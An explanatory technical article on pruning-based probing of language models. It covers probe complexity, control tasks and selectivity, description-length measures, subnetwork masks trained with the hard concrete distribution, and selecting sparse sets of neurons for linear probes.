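# Pruning-based probing: testing what a language model encodes with small subnetworks and few neurons

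## What a probe measures and why its complexity matters

Pruning-based probing is a group of methods for finding out what a language model encodes about its text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Language models learn by predicting words in large collections of text where nobody has labelled the nouns, so whether they form something like the category "noun" has to be tested. The usual test uses a probe, a small predictor that learns from labelled examples to read a property from the model's internal numbers while the model itself stays frozen. An old worry about ordinary probes is that a capable one can learn the property by itself. Pruning-based probes therefore leave the predictor as little as possible to learn. Pruning a network means switching parts of it off, and these probes select parts of the frozen model, either a subnetwork or a handful of neurons.

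### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions:

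h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running total h the residual stream. Attn is the attention step, which moves information between positions in the text. For example, it can add information about "will" to the vector for "book", the word after it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W₁, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂.

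The entries of these matrices are the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every sentence. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular sentence. A neuron is one unit of a layer, so it has one activation per token. Inside the MLP, between W₁ and W₂, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat individual neurons there as meaningful units. The residual stream has no such function, so a property can lie along any direction and need not line up with any one neuron. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues consider this a hypothesis, not an established fact about large models. Superposition matters for any method that looks for a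 property in a few neurons.

### The standard experiment

Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. The word "book" is a verb in "she will book a table" and a noun in "she read the book", so the right tag depends on context. A researcher takes a human-labeled corpus, commonly the Penn Treebank, which has newspaper text with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. They run every sentence through the frozen model, store the activation vector h of each word at one layer, train a classifier to predict the tag from h, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.

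The standard classifier is the dense linear probe:

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

The linear probe gives each tag a score, a weighted sum of all the numbers in h plus a constant, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, ŷ = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative numbers to zero, so it can learn non-linear patterns. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the linear probe has about 46,000 parameters, and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

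Even if the probe reaches 97% accuracy, the probe rather than the model may have sorted the words into nouns and verbs. The vector for a word usually identifies the word, and a probe that can tell words apart can learn a list: "table" is a noun, "quickly" is an adverb. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that giving every word its most common tag in the training data is right 89.9% of the time, so a probe could score about 90% on a model that encodes nothing about grammar.

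### Random models and random labels

One check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman did this with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. They set every weight to a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, froze the network, and trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units on its activations. With all the labelled data, the probe reached 93.8% on the untrained network, about three points below the 97.0% it reached on the best trained language model.

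With only 1% of the labelled data, the probe scored 74.5% on the untrained network and 94.8% on the trained one. The untrained network's score now fell below that of the simple word list, which was 81.8%. Zhang and Bowman explain that a random network scrambles the words without losing them, so a probe with plenty of examples can memorise which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the vector, and probes on the untrained networks did better than those on all the trained ones.

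Later studies often keep part of the trained model, such as the word vectors at the bottom, and randomise the rest. A reset model is one with some or all of its trained weights replaced by random ones. Comparing probe accuracy on trained and reset models has a weakness that follows from the neighbouring-word test. If words are easier to identify in a random network than in a trained one, the probe may be doing different things in the two cases, which makes the accuracy gap hard to interpret.

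Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels instead of the model. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, with roughly the tag frequencies of the real data, and attached it to that word everywhere. If the draw makes "table" a past-tense verb, then every "table" in the corpus is one, whatever the sentence. No knowledge of English helps with this task, which they call a control task. A probe can succeed only by telling the words apart and memorising an answer for each. They then define

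selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In an invented example, probe A gets 94% of the real tags and 55% of the control tags right, so its selectivity is 39 points. Probe B gets 95% and 90%, so its selectivity is 5 points. B is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it can also learn 90% of a set of meaningless labels. It might therefore get most of its 95% by memorizing a tag for each word, which makes its accuracy weak evidence about the model. A is worse at memorizing and still gets 94%, which suggests that the model's activations made the tags easy to find. The 39 points are not the share of A's accuracy that comes from the model. A third probe with 60% and 21% would have the same selectivity but would be a poor probe.

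Hewitt and Liang's own measurements come from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model of 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The big MLP probe gains a tenth of a point over the linear probe on the real tags and more than twenty points on the random ones. In the lower two rows, the probe has to compress the vector to ten numbers. This barely reduces accuracy, so the default probes were far larger than the task required. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it barely changed the MLP probe's selectivity (4.1 points). Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so linearity alone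 doesn't prevent memorising.

Hewitt and Liang's analysis of individual errors suggests what the MLP probe's extra capacity does. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun". If so, the combination came from the probe and isn't evidence of what the model encodes.

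Selectivity also helps with the difficulty about reset models. A linear probe scores 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a reset model with trained word vectors and random weights above them. The accuracies are nearly equal, but selectivity is 31.4 for the trained model and 20.6 for the reset one. The probe has less access to word identity in the trained layer and does just as well, so it must be drawing on something else there.

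### Counting the effort

Both checks depend on a choice the researcher must make by hand. Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the probe's training data before the trained model clearly outperformed the untrained one, and Hewitt and Liang had to reduce the probe's size to get high selectivity with an MLP. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines data and size into a single measure.

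They treat probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, a tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is one bit for a tag at 50%, and about a seventieth of a bit at 99%. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice must pay for that as well:

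description length = bits for the tags, given the probe + bits for the probe

Two codes include the probe's complexity in the message length. The variational code gives each weight a probability distribution instead of an exact value. Sending the weights adds KL(β‖α) to the message length, which measures how far the distribution β after training has moved from the distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. A weight that doesn't need a precise value adds few bits. The online code sends no weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this through the whole dataset. If the probe learns the property from a few examples, most of the tags take few bits to send. The variational code penalises large probes, and the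 online code penalises probes that need a lot of data. Earlier researchers had adjusted probe size and the amount of training data by hand.

On ELMo's first layer, the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random control tags, while accuracy differed much less, at 97.5% and 91.9%. On the word vectors below that layer, the MLP probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was still longer for the control tags, at 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them and description length in none. Their variational method also prunes the probe, though not the model, by removing neurons the probe does not need. The probe for ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and ended with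 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

The measure separates trained from reset models less sharply. In a second set of experiments on other data, part-of-speech tags took 209 kilobits to encode using ELMo's first layer and 273 using a reset version. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the second layer gave a shorter variational code in the reset model (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 in the trained model) but a shorter online code in the trained model (55 against 65). So the two codes can disagree when the differences are small.

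*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for a whole family of probes rather than picking a single one. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the family is both more accurate and less complex, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. Researchers can compare two representations by plotting their frontiers together. For a single score, they can use the area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, if they cap the complexity, since the area is otherwise undefined. They still have to choose a measure of complexity, and parameter count and capacity to memorise may rank probes differently.

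Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that how accuracy changes with probe complexity is informative. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy barely rises from the rank-10 linear probe (97.0%) to the largest MLP (97.3%). For dependency edges, the links between each word and the word it grammatically depends on, accuracy was 89.0% with no hidden layer, 92.3% with one and 93.9% with two. The larger probes had selectivities near zero on that task, so it is hard to know whether they found non-linear structure in ELMo or built the structure themselves. Hewitt and Liang lean towards the first explanation for at least some of the gain.

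### The case for the most accurate probe

All of this assumes that a powerful probe is something to guard against. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny it, and their argument is a good one. What we want to know, they hold, is how much information the activations R contain about the tag T, and information theory already has a name for that quantity, mutual information:

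I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is our uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations, and H(T|R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T|R) exactly, because that would require the true probabilities. A probe q gives an estimate, its cross-entropy H_q(T|R), and this is always too high, by an amount that depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It follows that

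I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

Every probe therefore underestimates the information in R, apart from sampling error, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy underestimates it least. Restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy, because learning the task from R is how one finds out that R contains the information. Memorising words is not an objection either, since a word's identity is information about its tag, and the activations contain that information if they reveal the word. A linear probe can also miss a property that the model stores in a non-linear form, which may have happened with the dependency edges.

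Pimentel and colleagues still use a baseline, a control function that reduces the activations to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. They measure how much information this loses. For part-of-speech tags, BERT (an early transformer) gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels it did so in all eleven, but by 12% at most. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent, so the two camps may disagree less about the choice of control than they appear to.

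As Pimentel and colleagues point out, a model's activations carry exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text, so mutual information can't tell us what the model has added. The model computes its activations only from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tag than the sentence does. They can't contain less either if no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is a mild assumption. The same reasoning seems to apply to every layer, and to a network with random weights. A perfect probe would return the same number for all of them, and that number would be a property of English rather than of the model. Similarly, an encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but we would not usually say that encryption has organised it for the reader.

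This is why Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction". Voita and Titov propose description length, in which the bits for the tags relate to mutual information and the bits for the probe measure the effort. I(T;R) remains the right target for some purposes, such as auditing a system for leaks of personal data, where the auditor wants to know what anyone could recover and should use the strongest probe available. Studying what training has built into the model requires a limit on the probe's complexity, though it is harder to say where to set it. Perhaps the best argument for a linear probe is that later layers read the residual stream through weight matrices, so whatever the probe finds is at least in a form they could use directly.

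### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if some stated kind of probe can recover it, but later layers may not use it. The model uses the information only if removing or changing it alters the output in the expected way. Neither high selectivity nor a short code shows that the model uses a property because, as Barez and colleagues note, activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

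In a recent example, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*) asked open models from 2024 (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with two to nine billion parameters) how often a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always one, two or three, and the models did about as well as guessing, at around 33%. Linear probes on the activations at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. No word appeared in both the probes' training and test data, so the probes could not have succeeded by memorising words. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the probes were trained to count and read an earlier position than the one from which the model answers. At that later position, the probes stayed below 80% in the one model where the study compared positions. Even so, the count was often decodable when the model's answer was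 wrong.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene on the model. For instance, they can delete from the activations the direction that the probe reads and check whether the output changes. If it does, and the deletion damaged nothing else, this is evidence that the model uses the information. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

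Pruning-based probes address the problem of a probe learning the task itself instead of revealing what the model already encodes. A subnetwork probe keeps the model's trained weights fixed and learns only which ones to switch off, plus a small classification head. A sparse neuron probe is a linear classifier that can read only a few neurons, at most k in the k-sparse case.

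## How a subnetwork is found and used as a probe

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced the subnetwork probe in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* and tested it on BERT-base, which has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Load the trained model and freeze its weights.
2. Attach a classification head, a small predictor that turns the last layer's vectors into labels.
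3. Give each weight, or each group of weights, a switch with an adjustable number θ. The higher θ is, the more likely the switch is to be on.
4. Run labelled sentences through the model with some switches off, and compare the head's answers with the labels.
5. Adjust the head and all the θs together to reduce the errors, with a penalty on switches that are likely to be on.
6. Fix each switch as on or off, and measure accuracy on new sentences.

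For part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations), Cao and colleagues use a head with the same form as a dense linear probe. For dependency parsing, they use a biaffine head, which scores pairs of words. They train on 12,541 English sentences for tags and dependencies and 13,862 for names.

In symbols, the probe is

f(x) = head(g(x; φ * Z))

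where x is the sentence, g is the model without the head, φ is the list of its weights and Z is the mask. The star multiplies each weight by the value of its switch.

A toy layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what a mask can do. Let the input be (2, 1) and the weight matrix

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −1 |
| To output 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The layer computes 1·2 − 1·1 = 1 and 0.5·2 + 1·1 = 2, so its output is (1, 2). Switching off only the weight of −1 gives (2, 2), and switching off the whole second column gives (2, 1). In both cases the first output goes up because the mask removes a negative weight. So a mask can uncover signals that other weights were cancelling, as well as reduce outputs.

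### Why the switches have to be soft

Even one switch for each of 72 matrices allows 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, subnetworks. That is too many to try, so Cao and colleagues use gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. It calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect the error, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

Gradient descent can't train an ordinary on/off switch. Suppose a switch is on whenever its parameter θ is above zero. Changing θ from 0.8 to 0.81 leaves the switch on, so the network and its error stay the same. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move θ.

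Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, got around this with an approximation. They took an image classifier, froze its weights, and gave each weight a real-valued score. A weight stays on if its score is at least 0.005 and is otherwise zero. When calculating gradients, they ignore the threshold and update the score as if it were the switch itself. For a weight w that connects input x to output y, the update depends on

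(gradient of the error with respect to y) · w · x

so large weights get large updates. All scores start at 0.01, which means that training begins with the full network. At the end, Mallya and colleagues discard the scores and store one bit per weight, plus a new classification layer. This is close to a subnetwork probe in everything but purpose, since they wanted the mask to teach the classifier new tasks.

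Cao and colleagues took their switches from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*. The L₀ norm of a list of weights is how many of them are not zero. Many pruning methods penalise the size of the weights instead, which is easier but also shrinks the weights they keep. An L₀ penalty is the same for a weight of 0.1 as for a weight of 10, so it doesn't push either to shrink. This suits a probe because the surviving weights are supposed to be the model's own. Louizos and colleagues trained the weights and the switches together to get smaller networks, whereas Cao and colleagues train only the switches and the head.

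Louizos and colleagues objected to ignoring the threshold, the approximation Mallya's group later used, because it biases the gradients. An existing alternative, the concrete distribution, replaces each switch with a random number between 0 and 1. This gives usable gradients, but the number is never exactly 0, so no weight is fully removed. Louizos and colleagues proposed the hard concrete distribution, which can produce exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still gives gradients for values in between.

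### The hard concrete distribution

At each training step, the method draws a random number U for every switch, uniformly between 0 and 1, and calculates

S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

Z = min(1, max(0, S(ζ − γ) + γ)), with γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1

The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature β concentrates S near 0 and 1, which makes the switch closer to on/off. The second line stretches S to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clamps it, so values below 0 become exactly 0 and values above 1 become exactly 1.

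Cao and colleagues do not report their temperature. A common choice is 2/3, which is the default in Captum, a software library for interpreting models. With that temperature and U = 0.3, two switches with opposite values of θ come out as follows:

| Calculation | θ = 2 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| log(0.3 / 0.7) | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Add θ | 1.15 | −2.85 |
| Divide by 2/3 | 1.73 | −4.27 |
| Apply the sigmoid | 0.849 | 0.014 |
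| Multiply by 1.2 and subtract 0.1 | 0.919 | −0.083 |
| Clamp | 0.92 | 0 |

During this step, a weight of 0.5 behind the first switch acts as 0.46, and any weight behind the second switch acts as 0. Both switches get new random numbers on the next step.

Because of the randomness, training can still adjust a switch that is usually off. In the example, a slightly higher θ for the first switch raises Z by about 0.23 times as much, so gradient descent can adjust that θ. The second switch is below the clamp, so a slightly higher θ has no effect. But when U falls between about 0.60 and 0.97, the second switch's Z is between 0 and 1, and training on the labelled data can raise or lower its θ. Averaged over many draws, the clamped value varies smoothly with θ.

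Programs have to keep U slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm is infinite. The *Tensor ops* module of auto_circuit, a code library that includes a later version of the method, limits U to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. According to the library's *Subnetwork probing* page, results can also be sensitive to the starting value of θ. The clamp on the switch probably explains this, because a switch that starts at θ = −6 is above zero in only about one draw in eighty, so the data rarely have a chance to turn it on.

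### The penalty for open switches

Training for accuracy alone would do little to switch off weights that don't reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues therefore penalise each switch according to its probability of being nonzero.

The formula for this probability follows from the definitions. The clamp gives 0 unless S is above 0.1/1.2, or one twelfth. Undoing the sigmoid turns this condition into

log(U / (1 − U)) > β log(0.1 / 1.1) − θ

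and for a uniform U, the probability that log(U / (1 − U)) exceeds −a is σ(a). So

P(Z ≠ 0) = σ(θ − β log(0.1 / 1.1))

At a temperature of 2/3, a switch is non-zero with probability σ(θ + 1.60), which is 0.97 for the switch with θ = 2 and 0.40 for the switch with θ = −2. By the same reasoning, the probability that a switch is exactly 1 is 0.60 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

The penalty R is the average of these probabilities over all d switches, and training minimises

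average error on the labels + λR

If the two example switches were the only ones, R would be about 0.69. The penalty depends on the probability rather than the particular draw, so it acts on every switch at every step, unlike the signal from the labels.

The number λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues let it rise to 1. Since R lies between 0 and 1, the penalty for a full network is then at most 1, and closing another 1% of the switches lowers the total loss if it raises the average error (measured as negative log probability) by less than 0.01. They keep λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half, and hold it constant for the last quarter. With 30 passes through the data, the first seven and a half have no penalty, which gives the search time to find weights that help with the task before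 it has to remove any. They added this schedule to the method of Louizos and colleagues.

The mask and the head also have different learning rates, 0.2 for the θs and 0.00005 for the head. Under Adam, the optimiser that Cao and colleagues use, a single step moves a number by roughly the learning rate, so a θ can go from −2 to 2 in about twenty steps while the head's weights move by about a thousandth. The mask can therefore settle much faster, but the head still has thousands of steps to learn in, so its low learning rate does not make it harmless.

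### From a soft mask to a subnetwork

After training, each switch has a θ but is still random, and the finished probe must use one fixed subnetwork. Cao and colleagues assume that each switch is either on or off when they count it as one bit, but they don't explain in the paper how they get that bit from θ.

Louizos and colleagues have a rule for using a trained network, which leaves out both the noise and the temperature:

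Ẑ = min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(θ) − 0.1))

This rule gives 0.96 for θ = 2 and 0.04 for θ = −2. It gives exactly 1 only when θ is above 2.4 and exactly 0 only when θ is below −2.4, so some switches can stay partly open. A partly open switch multiplies its weight by a number between 0 and 1, which can't be stored in one bit.

The missing step is most likely rounding. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), who adapted the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the original as locking the mask to binary values at the end of training. Their adaptation rounds every entry to 0 or 1. Rounding Ẑ at one half is the same as keeping the switches whose θ is above zero. NeuroSurgeon, a software library for this kind of masking, also offers continuous sparsification, which uses no random numbers. It multiplies θ by a factor that grows during training, making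 the sigmoid steeper. At evaluation, it keeps the weights with positive θ and drops those with negative θ.

Rounding changes the network after the head has been trained. The change is small if most θs are far from zero, but if many are close to zero, the rounded network differs substantially from the one whose outputs the head was trained on. The relevant accuracy is therefore that of the rounded network.

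Conmy and colleagues also differ from the original paper in saying that Cao and colleagues trained the linear probe after the mask. Cao and colleagues describe gradient descent on both, and NeuroSurgeon's reimplementation also trains the two at the same time. The order affects what a result means. In joint training, the search favours subnetworks whose output suits the current linear probe, and the probe adapts to whatever the mask leaves, so the two form a single predictor.

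### One switch for how many weights

A switch can control a single weight, a group of weights or a whole matrix. The formulas stay the same, and every weight in a group shares one θ. Cao and colleagues describe BERT-base as having 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, and vary the group size from a whole matrix down to one weight.

By default they use one switch per column, which they call masking neurons. In the usual notation, a column holds all the weights that multiply one number of the matrix's input. Turning a switch off removes that number from this matrix's input, but other matrices still receive it. This is a weaker intervention than switching off a neuron's activation, which would remove it for every later part of the model. With one switch per matrix, the search can only choose which matrices to keep. When a matrix is removed, the residual stream still carries the earlier vector past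 it.

Coarser masks also take fewer bits to write down. Like Voita and Titov, Cao and colleagues measure a probe's complexity in bits, but they use a simpler code, with one bit for every switch. For comparison, they use an MLP probe with one hidden layer,

MLP-1(x) = ReLU(LayerNorm(UVᵀx))

followed by the same kind of head. Here x is the vector from the model's last layer, LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard mean and spread, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. U and V each have 768 rows and r columns. The rank r limits how many numbers get through, and the two matrices together have 2 · 768 · r parameters.

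These parameters are real numbers, so the number of bits each one needs depends on how precisely it is written. A parameter between −1 and 1, written in steps of 1/128, needs 8 bits because it has 256 possible values. Cao and colleagues avoid choosing a precision by plotting two extremes, 1 bit and 32 bits per parameter.

| Probe | Trained numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, one switch per matrix | 72 | 72 |
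| Mask, one switch per 24 columns | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Mask, one switch per column | 55,296 | 55,296 |
| Mask, one switch per weight | 42,467,328 | 42,467,328 |
| MLP-1, rank 1 | 1,536 | 1,536 to 49,152 |
| MLP-1, rank 10 | 15,360 | 15,360 to 491,520 |
| MLP-1, full rank | 1,179,648 | 1,179,648 to 37,748,736 |

Subnetwork probes are simple only when many weights share a switch. The default mask, with one switch per column, takes 21 to 683 times fewer bits than the full-rank MLP probe. But masking individual weights takes more bits than any of the MLP probes, even if each MLP parameter is counted as 32 bits.

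The figure of 72 matrices may also be too simple. BERT-base has six weight matrices in each of its twelve layers, but the two in the MLP are 768 by 3,072, four times as large as the others. Counting in blocks of 768 by 768 would double every mask figure in the table. This hardly matters here, because the probes differ by factors of hundreds.

A probe that takes N bits to describe can memorise at most N bits of arbitrary answers. If each word is given one of 45 tags at random, storing a word's tag takes about 5.5 bits. A 72-bit mask could then store the tags of at most 13 words, while a 55,296-bit mask could in principle store those of about 10,000. The default mask is large enough to memorise a sizeable vocabulary, although gradient descent may not find a mask that does so.

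The penalty on open switches doesn't change the bit count. A mask with 55,296 switches takes 55,296 bits whether half of them are on or only ten. A more efficient code would use fewer bits for a very sparse mask. With a tenth of the switches on, it would need about 0.47 bits per switch, or some 26,000 in total. With one bit per switch, λ affects how sparse the mask is but not how simple it is, which depends on how many weights share a switch.

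### The head is not in the count

All these figures leave out the classification head, which has ordinary real-valued parameters and learns from the labels like any other probe. A head that chooses among the dataset's 17 universal part-of-speech tags would have 17 weights for each of the 768 numbers in the vector, plus 17 constants, for a total of 13,073 parameters. At 32 bits each, they would take about 418,000 bits, compared with 72 for the smallest mask.

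The MLP probe has the same head, so Cao and colleagues can fairly reply that leaving it out doesn't affect the difference in bits between the two probes. It does affect the ratio. A rank-1 MLP probe at 32 bits per parameter takes 683 times as many bits as the smallest mask without the head, but only 1.12 times as many when the head is included in both. Cao and colleagues plot on a logarithmic scale, so including the head would almost remove a large gap at the left-hand end of their plots.

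The omission matters even more for a claim such as "72 bits are enough to find parts of speech in BERT". The 72 bits specify a subnetwork from which a trained linear classifier can read parts of speech. The same classifier on the unmasked model is a dense linear probe, which would take zero bits on this scale. Finding out what the mask contributes requires comparing the masked model with that probe.

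Researchers can study some questions without the head. Conmy and colleagues remove it and train the mask so that the smaller network gives the same predictions as the full model. No part of the result then comes from a separately trained classifier. This works only for things the model already does in its output, such as completing a sentence with a particular name. BERT doesn't output part-of-speech tags, so a head has to learn which of BERT's vectors go with which tag.

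### Rerunning the model

An ordinary probe is trained on stored activations, but a subnetwork probe has to run the whole model at every training step, because each change to the mask changes the activations. For example, changing the mask in layer 3 changes the input to every later layer. Each step runs the masked model forwards and then calculates gradients back through it. This takes much more compute than training a linear classifier, and probably closer to the amount needed for fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's weights on the task.

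Cao and colleagues regard access to the whole model as a strength of their probe, because it isn't limited to the last layer's vector. Suppose that parts of speech are easiest to read after layer 3 and that later layers obscure them with other information. An ordinary probe on the last layer may need a hidden layer of its own to recover them. A subnetwork probe can close most of the switches in layers 4 to 12, so that the residual stream carries the vector from layer 3 to the head with fairly little change. This uses what the model has already computed instead of computing it again. However, the subnetwork probe also has the advantage of a choice of layers, which an MLP probe fixed to the last layer lacks. To separate the two advantages, one would have to select the MLP probe's layer as well.

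The same freedom makes the result harder to interpret. The subnetwork's weights are the model's own, but the head may receive vectors that the full model never produces for any sentence. In the toy layer above, the output (2, 2) appeared only after the mask removed a weight that was lowering the first number. High accuracy from a linear probe shows that a linear classifier can read the property from the model's actual activations, while high accuracy from a subnetwork probe shows that part of the trained weights, run by itself and read by a trained head, can separate the labels.

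## How a few neurons are selected and used as a probe

A sparse neuron probe leaves the model intact, so unlike the head of a subnetwork probe, it receives only activations that the full model produces. The hard part is choosing which neurons it should read.

For a property with a yes/no answer, such as whether a word is a noun, a k-sparse probe solves

minimise Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w · xᵢ + b), with at most k non-zero weights in w

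where xᵢ holds the activations of all d neurons in a layer for example i, and yᵢ is the label. A property with many values, such as part of speech, becomes a series of yes/no questions with one probe each.

A layer of 3,072 neurons has about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ subsets of five. A computer fitting a thousand classifiers a second would need over 70,000 years to try them all. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, or exact methods that are fast on some data and slow on other data.

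### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest shortcut scores each neuron by the difference between its class means:

sⱼ = |mean of neuron j on positive examples − mean of neuron j on negative examples|

If a neuron's activation averages 2.1 on French text and 0.3 on all other text, its score is the difference, 1.8. The probe uses the k neurons with the highest scores. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies this method to neurons of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 113 tasks, with k from 1 to 32.

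The score depends on a neuron's scale, so a neuron whose activations are ten times as large as another's scores ten times as high for the same degree of separation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which selects units from learned dictionaries instead of neurons, corrects for this by first dividing each unit's activations by their mean non-zero value.

Scoring each neuron aⱼ by its mutual information with the label, I(T; aⱼ), avoids the problem of scale. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate the same quantity for whole vectors. Mutual information picks up any kind of relation between neuron and label, including some that a linear classifier can't use. Suppose a neuron has activation −2 or 2 for verbs and 0 for all other words. Its activation identifies verbs perfectly, but no single threshold separates them from the rest. If −2 and 2 are equally common among verbs, both class means are 0, so the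 difference of means is also 0.

Neither score accounts for what the other neurons contribute. Two neurons that carry the same signal both rank highly, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. Two neurons that are informative only in combination may rank low.

### Selecting neurons by their weights

A classifier trained on all the neurons at once can take overlap into account. With an L1 penalty, training minimises

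error + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so a weight that does little to reduce the error ends at exactly zero. A squared penalty, λ Σⱼ wⱼ², pulls less as the weight shrinks, so it produces many small weights but few zeros.

The two penalties also treat duplicates differently. If two neurons carry the same signal, L1 tends to keep one of them, and small changes in the data can affect which. The squared penalty divides the weight between them. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combined the two in what statisticians call an elastic net:

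error + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

They trained this classifier on LSTM translation and language models and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. For a task with many tags, they began the list with each tag's highest-weighted neurons, taking just enough to make up a small percentage of that tag's total weight. They then raised the percentage and added the newly included neurons to the end of the list.

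A neuron's weight in the probe is an imperfect guide to its importance, because a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large activations. The weight also depends on the penalty and on which other neurons are available.

Adaptive thresholding reduces this last problem by pruning in stages. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the largest early study of sparse neuron probes. They train an elastic-net classifier on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain on them, and repeat with a smaller k. If one stage removes one of two duplicate neurons, retraining can shift its weight to the other before the next stage.

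### Adding neurons with a Gaussian probe

One can also start with no neurons and repeatedly add the one that helps most. Picking 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way would require training 768 probes for the first choice, 767 for the second, and so on, about 37,000 in total. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) avoids this by using a probe that needs training only once.

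They fit a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the vectors of each value v of a property, for example one to past-tense verbs and one to present-tense verbs. Each has a mean μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how the dimensions vary together. To get the probe for a subset C of dimensions, they delete the other entries from μᵥ and Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives

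p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) · N(h_C; μᵥ,C, Σᵥ,C)

Each step adds the dimension that gives the correct values the highest probability on validation data. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also uses a single set of parameters for all subsets, but learns them with a different kind of model.

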